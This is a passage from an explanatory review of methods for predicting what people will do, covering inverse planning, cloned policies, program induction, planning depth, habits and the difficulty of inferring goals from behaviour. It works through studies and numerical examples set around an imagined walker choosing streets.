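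The result supports the claim that goal-based models need less data, but the conditions strongly favoured the goal-based model. Its assumptions about this driver were exactly right, and its training on solo driving happened to give it a helpful starting point, with some weight on avoiding other cars. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that with a different starting point, and recordings in which the cars never affected each other, it could have got stuck in the same way as the network.

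### When the assumptions about the driver are false

Real drivers don't match a model's assumptions exactly, so Swamy and colleagues altered the simulated driver in eight ways and retrained the models. Three changes affected how the driver plans. One driver had blind spots, one swerved away whenever the robot angled slightly towards its lane, and one looked only one step ahead. Four changes affected what the driver wants or can do. One driver minded cars in front more than cars alongside, one could accelerate and turn only half as hard, one disliked having a car in its blind spot, and one drove slowly and stopped if another car came up close behind. The eighth driver was aggressive and tried to stay ahead of the robot.

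The goal-based model again did better with little data, and in most cases the network matched it once there was more. But the network never did better than the goal-based model, even where the goal-based assumptions were false and data was plentiful. This seems to contradict the claim that learned policies do better given enough data.

Swamy and colleagues traced the result to the robot's planner, which looked only a few steps ahead. The goal-based model wrongly predicted that the aggressive driver would slow down, so the robot merged in front, and this error made up for the planner's short horizon. Suppose that merging loses the robot 3 points within those few steps and gains it 10 points afterwards. With an accurate prediction, the planner counts only the loss, so the robot waits. If the model wrongly predicts that the driver will yield, the planner counts no loss, so the robot merges and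 ends up 7 points ahead.

Swamy and colleagues measured the reward the robot earned, which depends on how useful a prediction is as well as how accurate. In an earlier version of the task, the robot came up from behind and tried to get the driver to move over. Almost any wrong prediction led to the right plan, so random predictions would have been as useful as accurate ones. A predictor's cross-entropy score would not improve because a wrong prediction happened to be useful. They expect that in general, with enough data from the right situations, the network would do better.

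### People as short programs

Some behaviour is easier to describe as a routine than as a goal or a table of probabilities. Someone at a pedestrian crossing waits for the green light and then walks, and an onlooker can predict this without knowing where they are going. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in ROTE, a prediction method that represents a person as a short computer program.

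ROTE gives a language model a record of what someone has done so far, typically 20 actions, and asks it for a concise Python program that would produce the same actions. It repeats this to get 30 candidate programs, and replaces any that fail to match even one of the recorded actions. Each program names a single action in each situation. Since people don't follow routines perfectly, ROTE gives that action a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε equally among the others. It then weights the programs by Bayes' rule:

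P(program | record) ∝ P(program) · Π P(action | situation, program)

Π multiplies the probabilities of all the recorded actions. The starting probability, P(program), is the probability the language model assigned to the program's text, which tends to be lower for longer programs. To predict the next action, ROTE runs the programs and takes a weighted average of their predictions.

Suppose there are six possible actions and ε is 0.1, so a program assigns probability 0.9 to the action it predicts and 0.02 to each of the others. One program walks back and forth between two walls, and another heads for the nearest green block. Over ten moves, the first matches the person nine times and the second seven times. The two extra matches multiply the odds in favour of the first program by (0.9 / 0.02)², or 2,025. Even if the second program started out ten times as probable as the first, the first is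 now about 200 times as probable.

This is the same calculation as inverse planning, with programs in place of goals, but it doesn't need to run a planner for every candidate goal. A program can still contain a route-finder if the behaviour requires one, so a short program can describe a habit, a plan or a mixture of the two.

Jha and colleagues tested ROTE on a 10 × 10 grid with walls and coloured blocks. They wrote ten scripts for simulated agents, such as patrolling the walls clockwise or carrying a green block to a corner, and had ROTE and the other methods predict an agent's next ten actions. They also recorded ten people acting out the same scripts in their own way. The table gives the best accuracy reported for each method that uses a language model.

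| Method | Simulated agents | People acting out scripts |
|---|---|---|
| ROTE | 52.2% | 32.9% |
| Language model asked for the actions directly | 34.0% | 17.6% |
| Inverse planning with goals proposed by a language model | 20.2% | 15.6% |
| Random guess | 16.7% | 16.7% |

ROTE also predicted both groups significantly better than behaviour cloning, even though the latter had trained on 900 recordings of the simulated agents. However, ROTE had more data than its 20 actions. Its language model had already trained on a lot of computer code, which Jha and colleagues note is rich in grid worlds and programs for the agents in them.

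The comparison with inverse planning is weaker evidence. Inverse planning did no better than chance on people, and with two of the three language models tested, it scored zero on both groups. Zero is much worse than chance, which suggests the method was not working properly in this setting. A planner built by hand for the grid might have done far better.

Jha and colleagues tested transfer by giving each method 20 steps of a simulated agent's behavior, then having it predict the agent's next ten actions on a different grid. ROTE reused the programs and weights from the original grid. It was less accurate on the new grid but still beat every other method. A program such as "turn round when you reach a wall" works wherever the walls are, while a behavior-cloning model that has linked turning to particular places has to relearn where to turn. They tested only scripted agents, so the result doesn't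 show that programs inferred from people would transfer as well.

ROTE takes longer than a clone to predict one step because it first has to generate and check the programs. Running them afterwards takes little compute. Methods that query a language model for every action take longer with each further step, so ROTE was orders of magnitude more efficient over long predictions.

In another study, 25 people watched 20 moves by one of the human players and predicted the next five. ROTE predicted the moves about as accurately as these people did, even though the people had first seen three other recordings of the same player. ROTE was better at predicting repetitive routines such as "move up if possible, otherwise down". The people were much better at predicting clockwise patrols and tasks with a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

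The experimenters asked the players to follow scripts, which favours a method that looks for scripts. In everyday life, people may not follow any routine short enough to write down. Jha and colleagues found some evidence of this limit when they restricted ROTE's programs to a strict set of states and transitions. Accuracy held up for the scripted agents but fell for simulated household helpers pursuing goals in rooms they could only partly see. The researchers suggest inverse planning may be better suited to such cases.

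### Learning from eight examples

Goal-based models have their clearest advantage when there are few examples and the agents actually pursue goals. The Baby Intuitions Benchmark creates these conditions with short animations based on experiments about what infants expect. In each episode, a model receives eight scenes of an agent's behaviour, such as going to a blue object and ignoring a red one, and then rates how plausible a ninth scene is. Episodes come in pairs that differ only in whether the ninth scene fits the first eight. A model succeeds on a pair if it rates the fitting scene as more plausible, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

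Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022) used a planner with the Boltzmann rule in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*. From the eight scenes, their model infers the agent's preferred object and β. It initially treats every possible set of preferences between the objects as equally likely, so if the agent chooses blue over red eight times, the probability that it chooses blue next is (8 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 90%. If the agent takes needless detours in all eight scenes, the model infers a low β and no longer predicts direct routes.

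They compared it with two cloned policies and a network that predicts the next frames of the video.

| What the model has to expect | Goal-based model | Best of the three networks |
|---|---|---|
| An agent takes an efficient route, unless it has been inefficient before | 96.0% | 88.8% |
| An agent goes for the object it chose before | 99.7% | 48.3% |
| A different agent may prefer a different object | 99.2% | 50.3% |
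| An agent settles for another object if its favourite is out of reach | 99.7% | 81.6% |
| An agent removes a barrier when it has to | 98.5% | 79.9% |

The networks did no better than chance on preferences. The goal-based model has a built-in assumption that an agent has a favourite object, so eight scenes are enough to infer which object it is. The networks also had to learn that agents have favourites at all. They scored higher than the goal-based model on a few of the simpler subtasks, for example 99.9% to 97.2% on one that tests whether an agent takes an unexpectedly long time.

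Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave the goal-based model a lot of help. They wrote its world model by hand, supplied exact positions instead of images, and tuned its ratings on 220 artificial episodes. Some of those episodes had implausible endings, which the benchmark's training set lacks. The agents were also animations designed to behave as infants expect, so the result shows how much a correct assumption about goals helps, but not how often that assumption is correct for people.

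### A changed map

A situation can be new because the surroundings have changed, because the person wants something else, or because the prediction is about a different person. The case for planning is strongest when only the surroundings have changed, such as when the council closes Mill Street, as long as the person knows about the closure and the learned preferences still apply.

Learned preferences can include circumstances specific to the setting where the data was collected. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) gives the example of a driver who avoids a toll road. The driver may dislike paying, but may also have to drop a child at school, have no suitable vehicle, not know the road is there, or be avoiding traffic. The GPS record may also have a gap. In each case, a flexible reward function can fit the detour as a dislike of that road, and it will then make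 wrong predictions when the traffic clears or the school moves.

A reward function can also fail if the new place contains something the recordings lack. *GIFT* (2026), a paper on robots that learn what people want, warns that a standard learned reward function may assign "arbitrary or misleading values" to situations its training data did not cover. For example, if none of the recorded streets had a tram line, the reward function's score for one means little.

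A closure also changes travel times on other roads. If half the drivers on a closed road move to the next one, that road slows down, and a planner using the old travel times will predict too many drivers there. Tran and colleagues say that predicting the effect of a closure or a toll therefore also requires a model of how travellers affect each other. Their review, which covers work up to August 2026, found that evidence on actual interventions and on transfer between road networks "remains limited". There is a good argument that planners still work when the map changes, but few studies have checked it against what people did after a change.

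A cloned policy still works on a changed map if the new junctions resemble recorded ones in the ways that matter to the people using them. It fails where people respond to something its inputs leave out, such as the barrier beyond the bridge.

### A changed goal

*A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling* (2022) provides better evidence from real people on new destinations. It used 24,470 taxi trips in part of Shanghai and tested predictions for destinations that weren't in any training trip. It compared a clone with a model that learns a reward and a policy together. In that model, one network generates simulated trips and another learns to tell them from real ones. The second network's output serves as the first network's reward.

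With 100 or 1,000 training trips, the clone did much worse than the reward-learning model, and worse than simple route-choice models with only a few weights. With 10,000 trips, it did about as well as the reward-learning model, which was the best of all. The simple models hardly improved with more data. So both sides' claims hold up here, since learning a reward helped when data was scarce and the clone caught up when it was plentiful. But the reward-learning model took longer to train. With 100 trips, it took about 100 minutes, compared with two for the clone.

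Both networks received the shortest distance from each street to the destination, which a route-finder had computed beforehand, and neither planned a route when making a prediction. These distances probably explain how the clone could handle new destinations at all, since the rule "take the street that brings you closer" applies to any destination. A clone given only the names of destinations would have had no information about how to reach a new one.

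A person may also start going to familiar places more or less often. In *HiVAE*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 walkers on the map of a real campus, then changed how often each one went to each place. They scored predictions from 0 (perfect) to 2 (completely confident in the wrong place). With 95% of the walk visible, a Bayesian goal model's error rose from 0.42 to 1.26 after the change, while their own learned model's error rose only from 0.10 to 0.13. They had expected the Bayesian model to be unaffected because it infers the destination from the current walk alone.

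This result is hard to interpret. Someone who has walked 95% of a shortest path has nearly revealed the destination, whatever their habits, so such a large rise may reflect how this particular Bayesian model was set up. The learned model's error was also almost the same whether a quarter of the walk was visible or nearly all of it, which is odd because seeing more should help.

### A changed person

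Swamy and colleagues also took models trained on the original simulated driver and tested them on the eight altered drivers without retraining. Both models still worked well enough when the changes were small. The goal-based model did better with the drivers who were slower, short-sighted, prone to panic or aggressive, and with the one who had blind spots. But the measure was again the robot's reward. Slower drivers are easier to merge in front of, so the robot could do well with them even if the model's predictions were poor.

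The evidence on real people comes from simpler choices. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (2022) fitted models of how people choose between lotteries in some domains and tested them in others. Economic models, which assume that people weigh outcomes in a particular way, transferred more reliably than two popular machine-learning algorithms. This result supports building in assumptions about what people value, but it provides no evidence about search because these choices involve no planning. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) adds that success with two-outcome lotteries may not extend to lotteries with more outcomes.

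A learned model can handle new people if it has trained on enough different ones. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026), the best model, after seeing an agent's whole path, identified the goal 56.9% of the time for agents absent from its training data and 55.6% of the time on the standard test. When it saw only a tenth of the path, it identified the goal 11.7% of the time for new agents and 13.9% on the standard test.

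Which method predicts a new person better depends on how that person differs from the earlier ones. A planner can adapt to someone with different preferences by changing a few weights, often after a handful of observations. If the new person plans differently, or follows a habit that no longer serves any goal, changing the weights won't help, and a clone trained on similar people will predict them better.

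## How far ahead people plan, and when they do not plan

Suppose Mill Street is quicker for the first two junctions but then runs into roadworks that add ten minutes. At the church, a walker who compares whole routes takes Park Street, while one who looks only two junctions ahead takes Mill Street, even if the roadworks are marked on their map. A program that knows both walkers' destination and preferences will still mispredict one of them unless it accounts for how far ahead each one looks.

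A person's planning depth is the number of steps they look ahead. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they estimate it by finding the depth at which a planning model's choices best match the person's.

### Estimating depth from moves

*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) studies how far ahead people plan in a game where two players take turns placing pieces on a 4 × 9 board and the first to get four in a row wins. People learn the game in a minute, but it has about 1.2 × 10^16 unfinished positions, so players have room to look further ahead.

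The model of a player starts with a quick score for any position. To calculate it, the model counts useful patterns, such as three pieces in a row with space for a fourth, multiplies each count by a weight and subtracts the opponent's total. It also gives credit for pieces near the centre and adds some random noise.

The model then searches by scoring every legal move and discarding (pruning) any that fall too far below the best one. Next it takes the line of play that currently looks best for both sides, scores the continuations at the end of that line, and uses those scores to revise the earlier ones. In one of the paper's examples, a move that first scored 2.3 drops to 0.3 once the search includes the opponent's best reply. If another line now looks better, the model extends that one instead. After each round it stops with a fixed probability, so a lower probability means a longer search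 on average.

The model also makes mistakes. Before each move, it randomly leaves out some of the patterns on the board for the whole search, and occasionally it plays a completely random move. If it leaves out the row that a move would complete, it may prune that winning move. Under the Boltzmann rule, a player almost never misses a win like this, because no other move comes close in value. The participants' moves suggested that the model should leave out each pattern roughly one time in five, and at that rate it leaves out the completed row just as often, however far ahead it searches.

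There is no practical formula for the probability that such a model makes a given move, because too many hidden random events lead up to it. Van Opheusden and colleagues therefore ran the model in each position until it made the move the person had made. If this takes K runs, the estimated log-probability is

−(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(K − 1))

or zero if the first run matches. A match on the fourth run gives −1.83. Single estimates are noisy, but on average they equal the true log-probability. A program then adjusted the model's ten parameters to make each person's moves as probable as possible. Fitting one person took about an hour on 20 processor cores.

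When 40 people played each other without a time limit, the fitted models predicted 40.8% of the moves held back for testing. The pattern scores, the search and the oversights were all essential to this accuracy. In further tests, the search also predicted how long people thought about a move (a correlation of 0.35) and which squares they looked at (0.54), which suggests that people were considering the moves that might follow. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* uses neural networks to estimate this game's noise ceiling, the best score any model could reach given how much people's choices vary. If a network predicts better than the planning model, people are doing something regular that the planning model leaves out.

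### What practice and time change

Van Opheusden and colleagues define depth as the length of the best line of moves when the search stops, averaged over a fixed set of positions. They had 30 people play over five sessions. Estimated depth rose by about 0.26 per session, or roughly one move between the first session and the last, and players overlooked fewer patterns. Their strength rose by 90 rating points, of which the researchers attribute 46 to fewer oversights and 36 to deeper planning. Players also moved faster in later sessions, so they weren't planning further by taking longer. Depth also rose with experience among 1,000 users of a phone version. This fits the finding in chess that search improves predictions more for stronger players.

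In another experiment, players had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. They planned further ahead with more time but played no better, apparently because they also overlooked more patterns at the longest limit. A program that adjusts only planning depth when the time limit changes would wrongly predict that they improve.

The fitted depths were mostly between 4 and 6, higher than earlier studies found or players' own accounts suggest. One reason is that the model stops at random and often keeps searching after its choice is settled. When van Opheusden and colleagues made it stop once its choice was unlikely to change, the estimates fell, and they couldn't tell from the moves alone how early people stop. The model also adds up noise along each line, so it plans later moves only loosely. An engineer therefore shouldn't use this model's figure of 5 in a program that searches every line exactly five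 moves deep. The difference between stronger and weaker players is more reliable, since it appeared in all the alternative models where the researchers could test it.

Planning depth also depends on the problem. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, people collected gems in problems that required looking between one and eight steps ahead. At each of the eight levels, most first attempts were best matched by a planner with the minimum depth needed, although someone who solves an eight-step problem by luck will also look like an eight-step planner. People may plan less far ahead in an unfamiliar game than practised players do. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* contrasts an "intuitive" model of newcomers with an expert model that searches to a depth of about five, based on van Opheusden and colleagues' data. A predictor should therefore let depth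 vary with the problem and the person's experience rather than fit one depth per person.

### When people stop thinking

Looking ahead takes time and effort, so a person who uses them well will think further only if this is likely to improve the choice enough to be worth it.

Suppose a walker knows that Mill Street takes 10 minutes and that Park Street takes 6, or 16 if the market is on. There is a 50% chance that the market is on, and the walker could work out whether it is. If they don't, they take Mill Street, because Park Street takes 11 minutes on average. If they do, they take Park Street half the time and Mill Street the other half, which averages 8 minutes. The thinking saves 2 minutes on average, so it is worthwhile if they would rather do it than walk for 2 more minutes.

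If Mill Street takes only 7 minutes, working out which street is quicker each day saves half a minute on average. A walker who finds that effort as bad as an extra minute of walking won't bother. They will take Mill Street even on days without a market, when Park Street is a minute quicker. On those days, a Boltzmann planner with β = 1 and the correct travel times assigns Park Street a 73% probability.

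The predictor needs a different stopping rule here, because a fixed depth can't reproduce someone who thinks hard about close choices and hardly at all about clear ones. People seem to behave roughly this way in experiments where they must click and then wait three seconds to see the gain or loss at each stop on a route. They mostly explore the path that looks best so far, and are more likely to stop once it is well ahead of the next best. When the large gains and losses are all at the far ends of the paths, they tend to look there first. Having to click may itself change how people plan, but van Opheusden and colleagues also acknowledge that their own model's stopping rule is less strategic than people's.

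### Planning on a simplified map

A person can also save effort by leaving things out of the map they plan with. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, call such a simplified picture a construal. They give a construal c the value

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − C(c)

VOR stands for "value of representation". π_c is the best plan according to the simplified picture, U(π_c) is how well that plan works in the real world, and C(c) is the number of things the person keeps in mind.

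Suppose a walk takes 10 minutes if the walker plans around roadworks and a closed footpath. Overlooking the roadworks adds 4 minutes, and overlooking the closure adds half a minute. The effort of keeping each in mind counts as one extra minute of walking. Ho and colleagues apply the Boltzmann rule to the choice of construal. With β = 1, this gives the last column.

| Kept in mind | Minutes walked | Mental cost | Total | Probability |
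|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.5 | 0 | 14.5 | 3% |
| Footpath only | 14 | 1 | 15 | 2% |
| Roadworks only | 10.5 | 1 | 11.5 | 59% |
| Both | 10 | 2 | 12 | 36% |

The walker will probably plan around the roadworks and then run into the closed footpath, even if the map in front of them shows both. A planner using the full map would predict this badly. To do better, it has to plan on each simplified map and average the results, weighted by these probabilities.

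To test the idea, Ho and colleagues had 161 people steer a dot through 12 mazes, each with seven visible obstacles. After each maze, the participants rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. The model predicted these ratings. In other versions of the experiment, it predicted which obstacles people remembered correctly and which hidden obstacles they uncovered by moving the mouse over them.

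Some obstacles lay far from the best route but still mattered for choosing it, so closeness to the route couldn't explain why people remembered them. To check whether seeing the maze or moving through it was enough to explain these memories, the researchers had one new group look at the same patterns without planning and another follow a trail of breadcrumbs along an earlier participant's path. The model still helped explain the original participants' memories after the researchers accounted for these groups' answers. It also held up against ten alternative explanations, including the possibility that people search the full map and notice the obstacles their search runs into.

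These experiments measured attention and memory, so they don't show how much a simplified map would improve predictions of the next move. Ho and colleagues also found the best construals by trying every combination of obstacles, 128 for a maze with seven, and they leave open how people find good ones. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people start simulating with very little in mind. The simulation guides where they look, and they add an object only when looking there reveals that it matters. The model made useful predictions while storing only a small share of the objects. A predictor built this way wouldn't need to compare every possible map.

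### The regular and the locked café

People sometimes act from habit instead of planning. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016) describes the usual account, in which a person acting from habit relies on a stored value for each action, based on how well it turned out before. The value changes only when the person takes the action again and experiences the result.

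An experiment on rats illustrates the difference between planning and habit. After the rats had learned to press a lever for food, the experimenter paired the food with illness while they were away from the lever. Moderately trained rats then stopped pressing, as a planner would, but extensively trained rats kept pressing.

Suppose a regular goes to the café every morning. Coffee is worth 10 points to them, and each minute of walking subtracts one. The café is 3 minutes away, so it scores 7. A bakery 5 minutes away also sells coffee and scores 5. At β = 1, a planning model and a habit model both predict an 88% chance that the regular goes to the café.

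Then the café closes for good, and the regular hears about it. Walking there now means finding it locked and going on to the bakery, another 4 minutes away, and that whole trip scores 3. The planner lowers its prediction to 12%. The habit model still has the old value of 7. Suppose each wasted trip moves that value halfway towards 3, first to 5 and then to 4.

| Chance of walking to the closed café | Planner | Habit model |
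|---|---|---|
| First morning | 12% | 88% |
| After one wasted trip | 12% | 50% |
| After two | 12% | 27% |

A policy cloned from the regular's earlier mornings would also predict a trip to the café. A single trip to the locked door is good evidence of habit only if the regular knew the café was closed.

Since most people act partly from habit and partly from plans, a program can combine a model of each in a Bayesian mixture. To set the starting weights, it can use evidence cited by Gershman and colleagues that repetition strengthens habits and that people rely on them more when their working memory is busy. They also cite virtual-maze studies in which most people, after repeating a route nine times, overlooked half of the shortcuts that later opened up. The program should therefore give habit more weight for a commuter on the phone than for a tourist with a map.

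### Do observers expect habits?

Gershman and colleagues tested whether people take account of habit when they predict what others will do. Participants watched someone take the same route home either two or eight times, then saw a new shortcut open. After two repetitions, 94% predicted that the person would take the shortcut, and after eight, 86% did. If real walkers are like those in the virtual mazes, the participants expected too much planning.

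When the experimenters mentioned habit, predictions that the person would stick to the old route rose with the number of repetitions, but levelled off at around 50%. When they did not mention it, the number of repetitions made no significant difference to these predictions.

Observers did expect a person to act out of habit in a different story. A new employee learns that his office door will jam if he turns the knob anticlockwise. Observers predicted which way he would turn it, on a scale from 0 (definitely anticlockwise) to 100 (definitely clockwise). The average answer was 83 if his doors at home opened clockwise and 41 if they opened anticlockwise, so in the second case they leaned towards expecting him to jam the door. With anticlockwise doors at home, the average fell to 33 when he was in a hurry and rose to 64 when he hesitated first.

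People can reason about habits, but they don't always do it unprompted. When engineers test a predictor, its agreement with human observers is therefore a poor substitute for its agreement with what people go on to do, because the observers may share the program's assumption that everyone is planning.

### Planners that make mistakes

Another approach keeps the planner but has it make the kinds of mistakes people make. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) builds on a model that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues proposed in 2020. In that model, a simulated person plans a few steps, carries them out and then plans again. The number of steps varies each time, and very short and very long plans are both unlikely. When searching for a plan, the simulated person usually explores the most promising situation first, but sometimes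 picks a less promising one.

Alanqary and colleagues add two other kinds of mistake. A person may carry out the wrong action, such as dropping a block by accident, or temporarily confuse the goal with a similar one and spell "paer" when they mean "pear".

In one puzzle, a character wants one of three gems, some of which are behind locked doors. Each key works only once. The character uses a key on the first door to the red gem without collecting the other keys it needs, and gets stuck at the second. A Boltzmann planner works out the consequences of every action in advance, so a model that assumes the character plans this way treats opening the first door as evidence against wanting the red gem. Human observers immediately concluded that the character did want it, and the model that assumes limited planning inferred the same.

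The limited planner can also predict the mistake before it happens. If the missing key matters only ten steps later, and the person looks that far ahead 30% of the time, the predicted chance of the mistake is about 70%. A Boltzmann planner could reach that figure only with a very low β, which would also make it predict random steps everywhere else.

Across all 16 scenes, the full model's inferences about the goal correlated at 0.87 with the average judgements of 18 observers. The models without limited planning did much worse on scenes with mistaken plans, but slightly better on scenes where the only mistakes were stray actions. The researchers designed the characters' paths to contain particular mistakes, so the correlation measures how well the model matches observers' judgements about goals, but not whether people make these mistakes as often as the model predicts, which matters more for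 predicting what they will do.

### Language models that expect too much

Language models learn partly from what people write about each other, so they may pick up the assumptions people make about others. Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* by comparing the predictions of several models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Opus, with a large dataset of human choices. The models' predictions were closer to expected value theory than people's real choices were. Under that theory, a person multiplies each prize by its probability, adds up the results for each option and takes the option with the highest total.

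If people maximized expected value, they would choose a 50% chance of £100, which has an expected value of £50, over a certain £45. Many people would take the £45. If 70% of people do, a program that assigns a 90% probability to their choosing the gamble has a cross-entropy of 1.64 nats, much worse than the 0.69 from an even guess.

When Liu and colleagues also asked the models to infer a person's preferences from their choices, the models' answers correlated strongly with those of human observers. A language model can therefore seem to understand people well, because it interprets their behaviour as other people would, but still predict their choices badly.

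The models in that study are now more than two years old. Newer ones often reason step by step before answering. This may improve their predictions if they use the extra steps to recall how people usually treat risk, but if they calculate which gamble is worth more, they may assign more probability to the wrong answer. An engineer can test this by scoring the same model on the same recorded choices with and without the reasoning. Further training on recorded choices, as in Centaur, is a more direct remedy, since it penalises the model whenever it predicts more rational choices than people make.

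## Whether goals can be told apart from mistakes

In the experiments on planning depth and habit, researchers could recognise a mistake because they already knew the person's goal. A walker who comes to a closed footpath has made a mistake if they wanted to get to the café quickly, but not if they wanted to check on the repairs. A program that has only a record of the walk must infer the goal and the mistakes together, and its guess about one affects its conclusion about the other.

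In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), Christiano asks whether unlimited data would make it possible to tell a person's goals from their mistakes. He imagines having a table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations, and a computer with unlimited computing power. The easy goal inference problem is to extract from the table any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Predicting what the person will do would only require looking it up in the table. But Christiano thinks inferring what they want remains a wide-open problem, and a very hard one even for simple decisions in a toy world.

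A program needs a model of a person's errors to separate their good decisions from their bad ones. Most methods treat errors as random noise around good decisions. Christiano objects that human decisions come from a tangle of processes that evolution shaped for reproduction, and that there may be no good answer to what a "perfect" version of a person would do. He doubts that describing how people fall short of their goals is any easier than describing all of their behaviour.

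He thinks narrow domains avoid the difficulty because people behave roughly rationally there and a simple error model is accurate enough. Someone driving across town mostly wants to arrive, and random noise accounts for most of their wrong turns. He doesn't expect this to work for designing a city, running a company or setting policy, where decisions have consequences well beyond one simple task. If a city has few cycle lanes, its designers may have cared little about cycling, underestimated the demand or run out of money. Because the shortage is the same on every street, a model with only random errors would infer that the designers wanted few lanes.

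### Three explanations for one walk

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't settle what a person wants. In their notation, the person's planner p, biases included, turns a reward function R into a policy. The program knows the person's policy π exactly and looks for a planner and a reward that satisfy

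p(R) = π

Suppose a person walking from the church to the café always takes Mill Street, a three-minute walk, instead of Park Street, a five-minute one. At least three combinations of a goal and a way of pursuing it explain this.

| Planner | Reward | Score for Mill Street | Score for Park Street | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the street with the highest score | −1 per minute until the café | −3 | −5 | Mill Street |
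| Takes the street with the lowest score | +1 per minute until the café | 3 | 5 | Mill Street |
| Takes Mill Street whatever the score | None | 0 | 0 | Mill Street |

Reversing the planner and the reward works for any person, however irrational. Let −p be the planner that first reverses the sign of every reward and then plans exactly as p would, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). If its input is already the reversed reward, the two reversals cancel:

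(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

The reversed pair therefore reproduces everything the person does, including habits and slips. The Boltzmann rule has the same symmetry, since exp(β · Q) stays the same if β and Q both change sign. Inverse reinforcement learning normally avoids the problem by assuming β is positive.

The planner that ignores the reward contains the whole policy π and returns it for any reward. With this planner, every reward function is compatible with what the person does.

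Some ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning is harmless, and some can be removed. Doubling every reward leaves the person's preferences in the same order, and if the person plans perfectly, observing them in enough different environments can rule out many other reward functions. The ambiguity Mindermann and Armstrong describe remains no matter how many environments the program observes. They compare it to the philosopher David Hume's argument that what ought to be can't be deduced from facts about what is.

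### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

A planner that minimises what a person wants sounds contrived, and scientists normally prefer simpler explanations. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a description of the planner and the reward. Their argument has three steps, illustrated here with invented lengths.

Suppose the shortest description of the walker's policy takes 1,000 bits. Any planner and reward that explain the policy can also generate it, given a short instruction to run the planner on the reward. If that instruction takes 20 bits, the planner and reward together must take at least 980 bits, because otherwise all three would describe the policy in fewer than 1,000.

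The planner that ignores the reward needs only the policy, which takes 1,000 bits, and an instruction to follow it, which takes another 20. This empty explanation is therefore 1,020 bits long, almost as short as any explanation can be.

Finally, reversing a planner and its reward takes only two minus signs, so the true pair and its reverse have nearly the same length, however long that is. One could still be a few bits shorter, but which one would depend on details such as whether the programming language has "maximise" or "minimise" built in.

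So simplicity isn't a reliable way to distinguish what someone wants from its opposite. Whether it also favours the empty explanation over the true one depends on how much longer the true one is. Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture that it is considerably longer. A standard preference for simplicity halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit. If the true explanation took 1,500 bits, 480 more than the empty one, this preference would make the empty explanation 2^480 times as probable.

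The evidence offered for the conjecture is that human biases are complicated. In one cited experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a person's planner would have to include how strong this effect is, why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and which behaviour counts as a mistake. People's judgements about what counts as a mistake vary between cultures and even with the order of the questions. This part of the argument is plausible but unproven, and the argument about reversed goals doesn't depend on it.

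Other measures of simplicity don't seem to help. An appendix to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* argues that the problem remains even if simplicity is measured by running time as well as length. Penalising only complicated rewards fails because the empty explanation has no reward to penalise. Penalising only complicated planners also fails, because a very simple planner can follow a reward that gives one point for whatever the person does, which implies that the person never makes a mistake.

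### Same predictions, opposite advice

Suppose the council now closes Mill Street beyond the bridge, so that going that way takes nine minutes. The walker who maximises the original reward takes Park Street because −5 is greater than −9, and the walker who minimises the reversed reward takes it because 5 is less than 9. The two explanations give the same predictions in any town, so a predictor can use either.

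The planner that ignores the reward contains the instruction "take Mill Street" but doesn't cover a closure. If it were built from Christiano's complete table, it would include an entry for the closure and predict as well as the others. Real records cover few situations, so in practice this planner has the same limits as a cloned policy.

A program designed to help would act differently under each of the three explanations. With the original reward, it leads the walker to the café by the quickest route. With the reversed reward, it keeps them walking for as long as possible without arriving. With no reward, it has no reason to prefer any route. Mindermann and Armstrong also draw on an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that no course of action is safe if every goal remains possible. Whatever the program does, there is some possible goal for which the result falls short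 of the best one by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

We can rule out most reversed goals by common sense, but more ordinary ambiguities remain. For example, the walker uses Park Street even though Mill Street is open and two minutes quicker. They may value the trees on Park Street as much as six minutes of walking, or they may wrongly believe that Mill Street is still closed. With β = 1, both explanations fit the walker's habit equally well, but they lead to different predictions when something changes.

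| Predicted chance of Park Street | Likes the trees | Thinks Mill Street is closed |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 98% | 98% |
| After a sign says that Mill Street is open | 98% | 12% |
| After the council fells the trees | 12% | 98% |

More observations help here. If the walker reads the sign and switches to Mill Street, the explanation based on trees fails. Someone could keep it by supposing that the sign made the walker stop liking trees, but this version predicts the same behaviour as the explanation based on a false belief. The difference matters to a predictor only when the explanations imply different behaviour in a situation it may have to predict.

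### Learning the biases from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn how a person plans instead of assuming it. They used a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. Training can adjust the network to match someone's behaviour when the rewards are known, or adjust the rewards to match it when the network is fixed.

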